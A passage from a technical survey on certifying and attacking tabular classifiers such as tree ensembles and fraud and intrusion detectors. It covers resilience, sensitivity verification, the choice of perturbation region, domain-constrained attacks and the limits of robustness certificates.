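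*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* uses verification tools for neural networks instead of smoothing. These tools can certify the network actually in use, but *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* notes that they have not scaled to networks with billions of parameters.

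## What a certificate says about rows that were not tested

A certificate for the $460 payment covers everything the fraudster can turn that payment into. It doesn't cover tomorrow's payments, which will have other amounts and come from other accounts. Certified accuracy is a share of the rows in one test set, so another sample from the same customers might have given a different share.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Beyond Robustness* with a drawing. A tree with three splits classifies ten rows with two numeric columns, and the attacker can change a row by up to 0.75 in ℓ1 distance. The tree classifies nine rows correctly and is robust on seven. On a second test set of nearly identical rows, it still classifies nine correctly but is robust on only four, because more of the rows lie close to a class boundary.

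To check whether this happens with real data, they took four public datasets and made 100 variants of each test set by replacing every row with a random one nearby. They kept only the variants on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. Across these variants, the robustness of an ordinary forest of seven trees on the diabetes data, with each column shifted by up to 0.04, ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%. On the breast cancer data, with shifts of up to 0.07, it ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%, while accuracy varied by only 1.5 percentage points.

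Measured robustness could differ more on a fresh sample of patients than it does between these variants. The diabetes test set has only about 154 rows, so a measured robustness of 65% has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

### Resilience

Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure. Let the neighbourhood N(x) be the set of rows that might have been in the test set in place of x. A classifier is resilient at x if it is robust at x and stable at every row in N(x). They don't require it to be correct at the neighbours, because nobody knows the neighbours' correct classes. In the drawing, with neighbours up to 0.5 away in each column, the share of resilient rows is 0.4 in both test sets.

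An ordinary verifier checks stability one row at a time, so it cannot check all of the infinitely many rows in N(x). Calzavara and colleagues instead use the trees alone to compute a part of the input space where the classifier is stable. They then check whether each test row's neighbourhood lies inside it.

This is easy to do by hand for the fraud detector if the device is fixed at emulator. The detector clears an emulator payment only if the amount is at most $400 and the account is older than 500 days. If the fraudster can change each numeric column by up to ε = 0.10, the input space divides as follows:

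| Emulator payments | Class | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Above $500, or from an account at most 400 days old | fraud | yes |
| At most $300, from an account older than 600 days | legitimate | yes |
| All others | fraud or legitimate | no |

The fraudulent payment x comes from a 350-day-old account. If its neighbours can differ from it by up to 0.05 in each column, their accounts are at most 400 days old, so they all lie in the stable part and the detector is resilient at x. If they can differ by up to 0.06, N(x) also contains a $460 payment from a 410-day-old account. The fraudster can change that to a $400 payment from a 510-day-old account, which the detector clears, so the detector is not resilient at x.

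For a tree, a program can find the unstable part by recording, at each leaf, the boxes of rows that reach the leaf unaltered and the boxes of rows that an attacker can move there. The tree may be unstable wherever an attacker can move rows that would reach a leaf of one class unaltered to a leaf of the other class.

A forest that predicts by vote can change its prediction only if at least one tree changes its vote. The program therefore collects the suspect boxes from all the trees and tests each against the whole forest. It discards the boxes where no attack changes the forest's class and, like the verifier Silva, splits the undecided ones. When it reaches its iteration limit, it counts every box still undecided as unstable, so the method is sound but incomplete.

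Covering the whole input space takes a lot of computation. On the diabetes data, the analysis took seconds for a forest of nine shallow trees but about 16 minutes on 20 threads for a forest of 17. Calzavara and colleagues report that early trials on images with 784 columns suggested the method may not scale that far. The analysis only has to run once per model, though, and the result applies to any test set.

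### The gap between robustness and resilience

In the experiments, the attacker could change only one column, while neighbours could differ in all of them:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Attacker's change to one column | Neighbours' change to every column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cod-rna | 59,535 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sensorless (2 of its 11 classes) | 10,638 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

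The method gives a lower bound on the share of resilient rows. The 100 variants of each test set give an upper bound, because a row can't be resilient if the forest failed to be robust at one of its sampled neighbours. These are the results for forests of seven trees, with ordinary training and with TREANT, the evasion-aware method described earlier:

| Dataset | Training | Robust | Resilient: lower and upper bound |
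|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | ordinary | 64.9% | 62.3–63.6% |
| | TREANT | 71.4% | 66.2–67.5% |
| Cod-rna | ordinary | 68.6% | 61.2–64.0% |
| | TREANT | 71.4% | 69.7–69.8% |
| Breast cancer | ordinary | 92.6% | 88.1–92.6% |
| | TREANT | 95.6% | 87.4–88.9% |
| Sensorless | ordinary | 98.5% | 91.2–93.5% |
| | TREANT | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Most of the gaps are a few percentage points, but some single trees had much larger ones. An ordinary tree of depth 5 on Sensorless was robust at 93.3% of the test rows but resilient at about 40%.

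Models can also rank differently on resilience than on robustness. On the breast cancer data, two trees of depth 5 had the same accuracy, but the TREANT tree was more robust than the ordinary one (94.1% against 91.1%) and less resilient (79.3% of rows against 87.4%). The bounds coincide for both trees, so these figures are exact.

### Resilience as robustness over a larger region

Suppose all columns are numeric, and P(x) and N(x) are the ℓ∞ balls around x of radius ε and ρ, respectively. Then a classifier is resilient at x exactly when it is robust at x over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε + ρ.

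A neighbour of x is at most ρ away from it, and an attack moves the neighbour by at most ε, so the attacked row is within ε + ρ of x. If the classifier assigns the same class to every point within that distance, no such attack on a neighbour can change its prediction.

For the other direction, suppose the classifier is resilient at x, and let w be any row within ε + ρ of x. The straight line from x to w contains a row z that is at most ρ from x and at most ε from w. We can move from x to z in steps no longer than ε. Every row along the way is in N(x), where the classifier is stable, so no step changes the class, and z has the same class as x. The classifier is also stable at z, so w has that class too.

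This agrees with the result for the fraud detector. With the device fixed, r* is 0.15, and the detector is still stable at exactly that distance. So 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 passes, and 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 fails.

The same steps work for the attacker in the experiments, who can change only one column. On Sensorless, resilience is equivalent to robustness against an attacker who can change one column by 0.23 and all the others by 0.03. The ordinary tree that dropped from 93.3% to 40% must have had many rows just beyond the original attacker's reach of 0.20. The region that the stronger attacker can reach is a union of boxes, one for each column that could take the larger change, so for ensembles this small, an exact box verifier could compute resilience without mapping the whole input space.

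The argument can fail for categorical columns, because there is no way to go part of the way from an emulator to a phone. Suppose the fraudster can change the amount and account age by up to 0.05 but can't change the device, while N(x) contains the same payment from either device. Consider a fraudulent $460 payment from a 600-day-old account:

| Device | Score | Class | Stable for changes of up to 0.05? |
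|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | 1.5 | fraud | yes |
| Phone | −0.5 | legitimate | yes |

The detector is resilient at the emulator payment, because it is correct there and stable at both rows. But it isn't robust over the combined region, which includes the phone payment that it clears. (If the fraudster could change the device too, the chain would work again, since switching to a phone would be a single allowed step.)

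On numeric columns, then, resilience adds no guarantee that a larger radius wouldn't. Calzavara and colleagues keep sampling and attack separate because a test row is only one of many that the data distribution could have produced, and a proof for that row doesn't cover the others. A bank can also justify N(x) and P(x) with different evidence, using customer records for N(x) and the fraudster's options for P(x).

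The separation matters more when neighbouring rows can belong to different classes. A payment from a phone may be legitimate even though a similar payment from an emulator is fraudulent. Resilience allows the detector to classify them differently, as long as the fraudster can't change either result. Robustness over the combined region would require the detector to give both the same class.

For numeric columns, the share of resilient rows is also a lower bound on robustness for any test set made by replacing rows with their neighbours, as long as each neighbour has the same correct class as the row it replaces. The bound does not cover customers who resemble nobody in the test set. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that resilience still depends on the data, though less than robustness does.

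### Global robustness and abstention

If all columns are numeric and the attacker can change each of them a little, no detector that uses both classes can be stable at every possible payment. A series of small allowed steps can lead from a payment that the detector flags to one that it clears. The class has to change at some step, and the detector is unstable at the payment just before that step.

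The argument holds only if a series of allowed changes can lead from one class to the other. For example, a detector that used only the device would be stable everywhere against a fraudster who can't change the device.

Another approach is to abstain on some rows. According to Calzavara and colleagues, Leino and colleagues train neural networks with an extra output, ⊥, for rows too close to a boundary to classify reliably. Such a network is globally robust if, for any two rows close to each other, both get the same output or at least one gets ⊥.

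Calzavara and colleagues can turn any classifier into a globally robust one by keeping its answer in the part of the input space where they have proved it stable and returning ⊥ everywhere else. If x is in the stable part, the original classifier gives every row in P(x) the same class as x, so the new one gives each of those rows either that class or ⊥.

For emulator payments and ε = 0.10, the fraud detector would abstain on the last group in the table of stable regions. That group covers 18% of the square formed by all amounts and account ages. The detector would still flag x, but the fraudster could make it abstain by using an account 100 days older.

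The value of the guarantee therefore depends on what the bank does with payments marked ⊥. If it lets them through, the fraudster has succeeded. If it blocks them all, it has a two-class detector again, which clears emulator payments of at most $300 from accounts older than 600 days and is unstable near those limits. Sending them to an investigator avoids both problems, as long as there aren't too many.

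Abstaining also reduces the number of correct answers. On cod-rna, the ordinary forest of seven trees classified 77.5% of the test rows correctly, and its abstaining version would classify 66.6% correctly. For the TREANT forest, the drop is smaller, from 75.0% to 71.3%.

Another global property is that changes to a chosen set of columns never have much effect, whatever the rest of the row contains. Calzavara and colleagues consider this too strict for most purposes, because a classifier that has it essentially doesn't use those columns. They note that in an earlier study, only models trained to have the property passed.

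### Sensitivity to chosen columns

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, look for violations of this kind of property. A classifier is sensitive to a set of columns F if two possible rows differ only in F but get different classes. If it isn't sensitive to F, an attacker who can change only the columns in F, to any values, can't change the class of any row. The property is also relevant to fairness when F contains columns such as race or sex.

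No change to a single column can clear x, but the fraud detector is still sensitive to each of its three columns, because the pair of rows that proves sensitivity can be anywhere in the input space. For example, a $460 payment from a 600-day-old account is flagged on an emulator and cleared on a phone.

Some of these changes of class involve scores close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues add a margin p and convert the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A change then counts only if one row has a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other has at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.15, the scores must be at least 0.62 and at most −0.62. The fraud detector is then still sensitive only to the amount, which can change a score from 1.5 to −1.5. Every change of class caused by the age or device alone involves a score of 0.5 or −0.5, which is too close to zero to count.

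Proving stability at a given row over a box is easy for stumps, but checking sensitivity is hard even for them because the verifier must also choose the values of the columns that stay the same. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that this check is NP-hard using the subset-sum problem, which is to find integers from a list that add up to a given total.

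Suppose the list is 3, 5 and 8 and the total is 11. Each integer gets a column with a stump that adds either that integer or 0. Another column has a stump that adds either −11.5 or −10.5. Changing this column raises the score by 1, which changes its sign only if the chosen integers add up to exactly 11. Choosing 3 and 8 gives 11, so the score goes from −0.5 to 0.5. Varshney and colleagues also show that stump ensembles are easy to check if the number of columns outside F is bounded.

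Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, encodes the trees much as the integer programs for r* do, but with two rows instead of one. It also requires the two rows to agree outside F and their totals to lie on opposite sides of the margin. The tool multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor α and rounds them to integers in the direction that makes a pair easier to find.

If the solver proves that no pair exists, the model isn't sensitive at that margin. If it finds a pair, rounding may have made the scores look more extreme than they are, by at most (m + 1)/α for m trees. The experiments use α = 10m, so this error is at most about 0.1 for large ensembles. The required scores are 0.62 and −0.62, so the two rows still get different classes.

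SensPB was much faster than a standard encoding for logic solvers. These are average times for checking one column:

| Model | Trees | SensPB | Standard encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5.8 s | 57 s |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 50 | 14.9 s | over an hour |
| HIGGS | 100 | 20 min | over an hour |

SensPB also reached the one-hour limit for some HIGGS columns. It was faster than Veritas, an existing verifier for tree ensembles, on all but the smallest models. But Veritas had to find the largest difference between two outputs, which is more than SensPB had to do.

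A sensitive pair may consist of rows that look nothing like real data. Varshney and colleagues show two images that a model classifies as a 3 and an 8, although both are meaningless blobs. Their tool, SViM, looks for pairs close to the training data. One of its methods gives priority to values that are common in each column, and another excludes regions that contain few training rows. They report that SViM handles up to 800 trees of depth 8 and is about ten times as fast as earlier methods.

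Realistic pairs are more useful to someone trying to repair a model. But if the tool excludes sparse regions, finding no pair doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a fraudster can submit data that doesn't resemble past customers' data.

### How much of the input space is sensitive

Finding one sensitive pair doesn't show whether the problem is rare or widespread. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into cells at the trees' thresholds, so the score is constant within each cell. It counts a cell as sensitive if changing only the chosen columns can reach another cell whose score differs by more than a gap G. The user also limits how many thresholds the change may cross. In the paper's example with two trees and two columns, 2 of the 9 cells are sensitive.

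The count is based on how much the score changes, not on whether the class changes. The fraud detector has eight cells, and moving the account age across its threshold always changes the score by 2. With G = 1.5, all eight cells are therefore sensitive to age, but the class changes in only four.

The share of cells can also be very different from the share of payments. The four cells where age changes the class contain phone payments above $400 and emulator payments up to $400. If 98% of payments are made by phone and are under $400, these four cells are half of all cells but contain at most 2% of payments. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The regulator would also need to check how many applicants fall in that 1%.

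The XCount tool fixes a pair of values for the chosen columns, removes the branches that those values rule out, and counts the cells where the two scores differ enough. It repeats this for every allowed pair. The same cell can turn up for more than one pair, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate the size of the combined set. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

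XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best tool. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems for ensembles with more than about 400 thresholds.

Naik and colleagues also used the counts to study regularisation, which penalises complicated trees during training. On the Adult census data, stronger regularisation generally reduced the number of sensitive cells and barely affected predictive performance. They made the counts comparable by dividing the input space at the thresholds of all the models together, because each model's own thresholds would have produced different cells.

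## How the choice of region changes the guarantee

Naik and colleagues had to divide the input space the same way for every model before they could compare the models' counts of sensitive cells. Certificates are also hard to compare when they cover different regions. One bank may have proved robustness to changes of up to 0.10 in each column, and another to changes that cost up to $45. Whether either proof implies the other depends on which rows the two regions contain.

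### Smaller regions and combined regions

A certificate that a classifier f is stable at x over a region P also holds for any region Q inside P, because every row z in Q is also in P, so f(z) = f(x). A row that breaks stability over Q also breaks it over any region that contains Q.

The certificate proves nothing about rows outside P. Reversing the classifier's prediction on every such row would leave the certificate correct, because it covers only rows in P.

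If f is stable at x over P and also over Q, it is stable at x over every row in either region. The two certificates don't cover rows outside both regions that combine changes from each. For example, with the device fixed at emulator, changing only the amount or only the account age never clears the payment x. Together, the certificates for these two kinds of change cover every row that differs from x in only one of the two columns. They don't cover (0.40, 0.51, emulator), which differs in both and gets past the detector.

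### Converting a radius from one norm to another

The subset rule makes it possible to translate a certificate from one norm to another. Take a certificate for an ℓ2 ball of radius R over d numeric columns, and look for the largest ℓ∞ ball inside it. If no column changes by more than r, each squared change is at most r², so the ℓ2 size of the whole change is at most

√(d·r²) = r√d.

An ℓ∞ ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R around the same row if r√d ≤ R, where d is the number of columns, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. The corners of any larger ℓ∞ ball, where every column changes by the full amount, lie outside the ℓ2 ball.

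With six numeric columns, an ℓ2 radius of 0.10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.10/√6, or about 0.041. On the fraud detector's amount scale, this reduces the guarantee from $100 to $41. The loss is greater by volume, since the largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside the six-dimensional ℓ2 ball fills less than 6% of it.

In the other direction nothing is lost from the radius. The largest single change is never more than the ℓ2 size, which is never more than the ℓ1 size, so a certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10 also covers the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of radius 0.10. For six columns, the guaranteed radii are:

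| Certificate with radius 0.10 | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| ℓ2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A converted radius can be well below the real one. For the payment x with the device fixed, r* is about 0.162 under ℓ2. Converting this to ℓ∞ for two columns gives 0.114, but the real r* under ℓ∞ is 0.15. The converted radius is smaller because it has to allow for an attack that changes both columns equally, while the nearest actual attack changes the account age much more than the amount. Running a verifier for the norm that matters, if one exists, is therefore better than converting.

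Only the columns that the attacker can change count towards d. If the attacker can't change four of the six, the divisor is √2 instead of √6, and the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius rises from 0.041 to 0.071.

### One payment, six regions

The fraud detector's result for the payment x depends on more than ε, as these six regions show. The amount can change by up to ε in all of them, and so can the account age unless it is fixed:

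| ε | Account age | Device | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | can change | fixed | 0.5 | stable |
| 0.10 | can change | can change | −1.5 | unstable |
| 0.10 | can change | can change, but phone payments can't exceed $300 | 0.5 | stable |
| 0.20 | can change | fixed | −1.5 | unstable |
| 0.20 | fixed | fixed | 0.5 | stable |
| 0.20 | fixed | can change, but phone payments can't exceed $300 | −1.5 | unstable |

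The bank's limit on phone payments restores stability at ε = 0.10, but not at ε = 0.20, where the amount can fall to $260. The fraudster can therefore send $300 from a phone, which the bank accepts and the detector clears.

The table also shows why a larger ε doesn't always mean a stronger guarantee. The detector is stable at ε = 0.20 if only the amount can change but unstable at ε = 0.10 if the device can change too, and neither of those regions contains the other.

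### Three ways to get the region wrong

Let A(x) be the set of rows that the attacker can really produce from x. The bank doesn't know A(x) exactly, so its own region P(x) can miss some of these rows, include others that the attacker can't produce, or do both:

| Error in P(x) | If the detector is stable over P(x) | If the verifier finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Too small: it misses rows in A(x) | An attack may still succeed | The attack is real |
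| Too large: it contains A(x) and other rows | No attack succeeds | The attacker may be unable to produce it |
| Wrong shape: it misses some rows in A(x) and adds others | An attack may still succeed | The attacker may be unable to produce it |

If a bank treats the device as unchangeable even though fraudsters have their own phones, the region is too small because it leaves out inputs they can produce. Letting the device change but ignoring the bank's own $300 limit makes the region too large, since it then includes inputs the limit rules out.

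An ℓ∞ ball can have the wrong shape for an attacker, such as a fraudster who can send any smaller payment but can't get an older account. With radius ε = 0.15, the ball omits all payments below $310, which this fraudster can send, and includes accounts up to 500 days old, which they can't get. Changing ε doesn't fix this, because including every smaller payment requires ε = 0.46, which also allows accounts up to 810 days old. The verifier then returns a counterexample that the fraudster can't use. A box with separate limits for each feature can include exactly the inputs available to this fraudster, and the detector is stable over that box.

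A region that is too large is safer for the bank than one that is too small, but training against too large a region can reduce accuracy, as Kireev and colleagues found with their $30 budget.

### Rows that belong to another class

A region can be too large even if every row in it is feasible. Suppose P(x) contains a row z whose true class differs from that of x. A perfect classifier gives x and z different classes, so it isn't stable at x. A classifier that is both stable and correct at x gives z the same class as x, so it misclassifies z.

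*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) calls such a mistake an invariance adversarial example, because the prediction stays the same when the true class changes. In the usual kind of adversarial example, only the prediction changes.

An experiment on images of handwritten digits, for which people can supply the true class, tested whether alterations within a set distance can change that class. For each test image, a program looked for the closest training image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people shown the result agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of images, and alterations made by hand succeeded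 on 88%.

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of that size gave the same answer as people on 60% of the images altered by the program and on 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates are still valid, because they guaranteed that the network would keep its answer, and it did so even where people now saw a different digit.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that image classifiers trained to resist ℓp changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr's group found the same even for models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.1.

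A smaller ball doesn't fully solve the problem. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest row of another true class. A ball with a radius below ε* avoids that row, but it may also leave out more distant rows of x's own class, which the classifier may then get wrong. A ball with a radius above ε* includes the row of the other class. Both problems would disappear with a distance that always put rows of the same class closer together than rows of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would let anyone classify a new row perfectly by copying the class of the nearest labelled example, as long as there was at least one example of each class.

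Kireev and colleagues reject the assumption that an altered row has to keep its true class, and require only that it is feasible. They argue that such a row is a valid threat if an attacker can afford it and achieves their goal with it.

This reply works well for fraud, because the class of a payment depends on who sends it and why. A fraudster who switches to a phone and lowers the payment to $400 is still committing fraud, even if honest customers send payments with the same values every day. Tramèr and colleagues assume that each input has one true class. That suits pictures of digits, but two payments with identical rows can belong to different classes, and then no detector that sees only these columns can be perfect. Robustness at x means flagging some honest customers whose payments look like the fraudster's altered one. The bank may decide that this is unacceptable, but leaving the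 altered payment out of the region wouldn't stop the fraudster from sending it.

The case for requiring stability under feasible, affordable changes is weaker when a change makes the person a better risk. Suppose a loan applicant who would have defaulted pays off an old debt and can now afford the loan. The change is feasible and affordable, and it could get the applicant the loan, but the lender loses nothing by approving them. If the classifier's decision stayed the same, it would reject a good borrower. If the applicant instead borrowed from a friend for a week to make their debts look smaller, their new row of data could be identical, but the lender would probably lose money by approving them.

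The choice of region therefore depends on whether a change alters the applicant's risk or only the record of it. Sharing another person's account to raise a credit score, as in Kireev and colleagues' loan experiment, changes only the record. If both kinds of change can produce the same row, no region can separate them, and the lender needs another column, such as the age of the applicant's newest debt.

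### Attacks that follow the rules of the domain

Both sides of this dispute would leave impossible rows out of the region. Experiments with attacks show how much this affects the results.

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) evaluated over 200 neural networks on five datasets whose columns obey known rules. The malware dataset has 7 rules and 24,222 columns, while the botnet traffic dataset has 360 rules and 756 columns. Their attack, CAA, combines a gradient-based search, which penalizes rule violations, and a genetic algorithm, which looks for rows that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

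These are the results for one of the datasets, on credit applications. Adversarial training means training on altered rows:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
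| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 12.1% |

Before the attack, the five networks' accuracies were within about three percentage points of each other. Under attack, only STG kept most of its accuracy. Adversarial training greatly helped TabTransformer and RLN, but it reduced STG's accuracy on unaltered rows to 15.6%. The attack barely affected the malware classifiers, even with ordinary training.

Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the rules. For networks with ordinary training, the results were unrelated to those of attacks that obeyed the rules. They conclude that ignoring the rules overstates robustness. The subset rule still applies to true robust accuracy, which can't be lower over the rows that obey the rules than over all the rows within the same distance, so the overstatement must come from the attacks. An attack that ignores the rules probably searches largely among rows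 that a real system would reject, so few of its successes remain once the invalid ones are discarded.

The intrusion detector that Silva and colleagues tested shows both effects. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make 737 records of intrusions look harmless. Boundary Attack, like HopSkipJump and unlike A2PM, was designed for images:

| Attack | Success with invalid rows allowed | Success with valid rows only |
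|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 12.2% |
| A2PM | not applicable | 84.5% |

As in the test described earlier, allowing invalid rows made the detector look weaker than it was, and converting those rows into valid ones afterwards made it look stronger than it was.

Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, discounts distant rows steeply. At twice its threshold of about 4, a row counts as a tenth, and at 147, the median distance for the unrestricted HopSkipJump attack, it counts as about one seven-hundredth. The tool then subtracts the average of three percentages from 100 to get a robustness score:

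- how often attacks reach the class they aim for,
- how often predictions change, and
- how much accuracy the model loses, relative to its original accuracy.

It discounts only the first two. With the most effective unrestricted attacks, the detector lost 81% of its accuracy and still scored 73, which the tool labels "robust", because the other two percentages had shrunk to almost nothing. The score for valid attacks was 13. A high score can therefore mean that the attacks failed, or that they succeeded with rows the tool barely counts. (The published results also contain at least one error: for one attack, the share of changed predictions is 9.4% before the discount and 10.2% after it, which the formula can't produce.)

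Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used CAA to attack TabPFN and TabICL, a similar network that also reads labelled examples together with the new row. They took three of the TabularBench datasets, covering credit applications, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care, and allowed changes up to a distance of 0.5. Their "robust accuracy" is the share of rows in the positive class that the model still recognises, so a model that put every row in that class would score 100%. Each entry gives this share before and after the attack:

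| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, second version | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

TabPFN and TabICL were about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. Newer versions of both may behave differently.

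Doubling the allowed distance from 0.5 to 1.0 hardly changed the results for TabPFN and TabICL, except on the intensive-care data. The domain rules may already have limited the attacker more than the distance did, or the attack may have failed to find the additional counterexamples. Two results on the phishing data suggest that the attack does miss some. Running the genetic algorithm for 200 generations instead of 50 more than halved the share of rows that the models still classified correctly. TabICL also classified only 17.5% of rows correctly when they were altered to fool a different network, RLN, compared with 20.3% after a direct attack on TabICL. The figures in the table are therefore upper bounds, and probably not tight ones.

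Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps the network's weights unchanged and replaces its labelled examples with altered versions. On the credit data, it raised the share from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. They limited the altered examples to a distance of 0.3 and attacked at 0.5, so the defence helped even though its region was smaller than the attacker's. The improvement was measured against only one attack and is not certified.

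### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their central theorem is that a certificate can exist for a correct prediction or a wrong one, so you can't tell from a certificate whether someone has altered the row. They give the example of a useless classifier that returns the same class for every row with a probability of 0.75. Randomized smoothing would certify it at every row, with a radius of 0.67σ.

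The same thing can happen with the fraud detector. Suppose the fraudster switches to a phone and lowers the payment to $300, and the detector labels the resulting row, (0.30, 0.35, phone), as legitimate. With the device fixed, the detector is stable at this row for changes of up to 0.10, as it is at the original x. A bank that checked certificates as payments arrived would therefore get the same certificate for this missed fraud as for the original payment, which the detector caught.

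Certified accuracy partly addresses this objection, because it counts only rows that the classifier gets right. But the bank can calculate it only on test rows, because it doesn't know the correct class of a payment that has just arrived.

Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant if the attacker can't go beyond the certified norm. A certificate for an incoming row can therefore rule out that such an attacker changed its class. Suppose a row z arrives and the detector is stable at z over a ball of radius ε. If the attacker can move a row by at most ε, the original row lies within ε of z, so it would have received the same class. The prediction may still be wrong, but not because the row was altered. A successful adversarial example can have a certificate only if its original lies outside the certified region. The $300 payment from a phone is such a case, because the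 original payment came from an emulator and so lies outside the region certified around the altered row.

This argument relies on the ball being symmetric, which means that if x is within ε of z, then z is within ε of x. Many regions used for tabular data aren't symmetric. If accounts can get older but not younger, a certificate for an incoming payment has to cover younger accounts, because the fraudster could have started from one of those.

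Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because someone who knows the certified radius can skip smaller changes. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The advice matters most against attackers who can only submit rows, since an attacker who has the whole model can run a verifier on it.

Their concern about users is harder to settle with a proof. A company that hears its model is "certified" may drop other protections, although a certificate against evasion doesn't stop anyone from poisoning the training data or stealing the model. Stating the region in plain words reduces this risk. A bank could easily misread "certified at 0.10", but it would know what to check if the certificate read "certified if the fraudster keeps the emulator and changes the amount by at most $100 and the account age by at most 100 days".

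### A distance defined by the trees

*Kernel of Partition Paths* (Mahler, 2026) defines the region from the model instead of the columns. Every node in a forest gets a weight, for example according to how much its split improved the predictions in training, and leaves get a weight of zero. The distance between two rows in one tree is the sum of the weights along the path from the first row's leaf up to the last node that both rows passed through, then down to the second row's leaf. Adding up these distances over all the trees and dividing by the total weight of the forest gives a number δ between 0 and 1.

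A linear model then makes the predictions. Its inputs record which nodes a row passes through, scaled so that the squared ℓ2 distance between the inputs for two rows is exactly δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of the two rows can then differ by at most ‖w‖√δ, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of the model's list of coefficients. If the model classifies x correctly with a score that is m away from zero, it gives the same class to every row with

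δ < (m / ‖w‖)².

If the fraud detector's three stumps are treated as a forest with equally weighted splits, the distance δ between two payments is the share of stumps that separate them. Writing the detector's score in Mahler's form gives ‖w‖ ≈ 7.14, and the score of x is 3.5, so the certified radius is (3.5 / 7.14)² ≈ 0.24. Flipping one stump moves a payment by 0.33, so the certificate covers only payments at distance zero from x, which flip no stumps. These are payments of more than $400 made from an emulator by an account at most 500 days old. Within this region, the amount can rise by $540 but can't fall by $60. The bound is loose, because the detector withstands any single flip.

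The distance handles numeric and categorical columns together and doesn't depend on their scale, because rescaling a column also rescales its thresholds. But it measures how differently the forest treats two rows, which may have little to do with an attacker's effort. If the amount is the most useful column for detecting fraud, crossing its threshold counts as a large change, even if it costs the fraudster only $30. Retraining the forest also changes the distance, so a radius of 0.24 for one model can't be compared with the same radius for another.

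The certified radii in Mahler's experiments were small. On a breast cancer dataset, the model classified 97.2% of test rows correctly, and the share with a certificate fell to half of that at δ ≈ 0.0017. On a spam email dataset, accuracy was 95.4%, and the certified share fell to half of that at δ ≈ 0.00003. For comparison, crossing a single threshold in a forest of 100 equally weighted stumps would be a distance of 0.01.

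Mahler stresses that the certificate applies to the linear model, not to the original forest, and that it doesn't cover arbitrary changes to the columns. To use it against a fraudster, a bank would have to show that every payment the fraudster can produce lies within the certified distance. More directly, the bank can run an ordinary box verifier on the linear model and get a certificate in dollars and days. This works because the linear model is itself a tree ensemble, in which each leaf's new value is the sum of the coefficients along the path to it.
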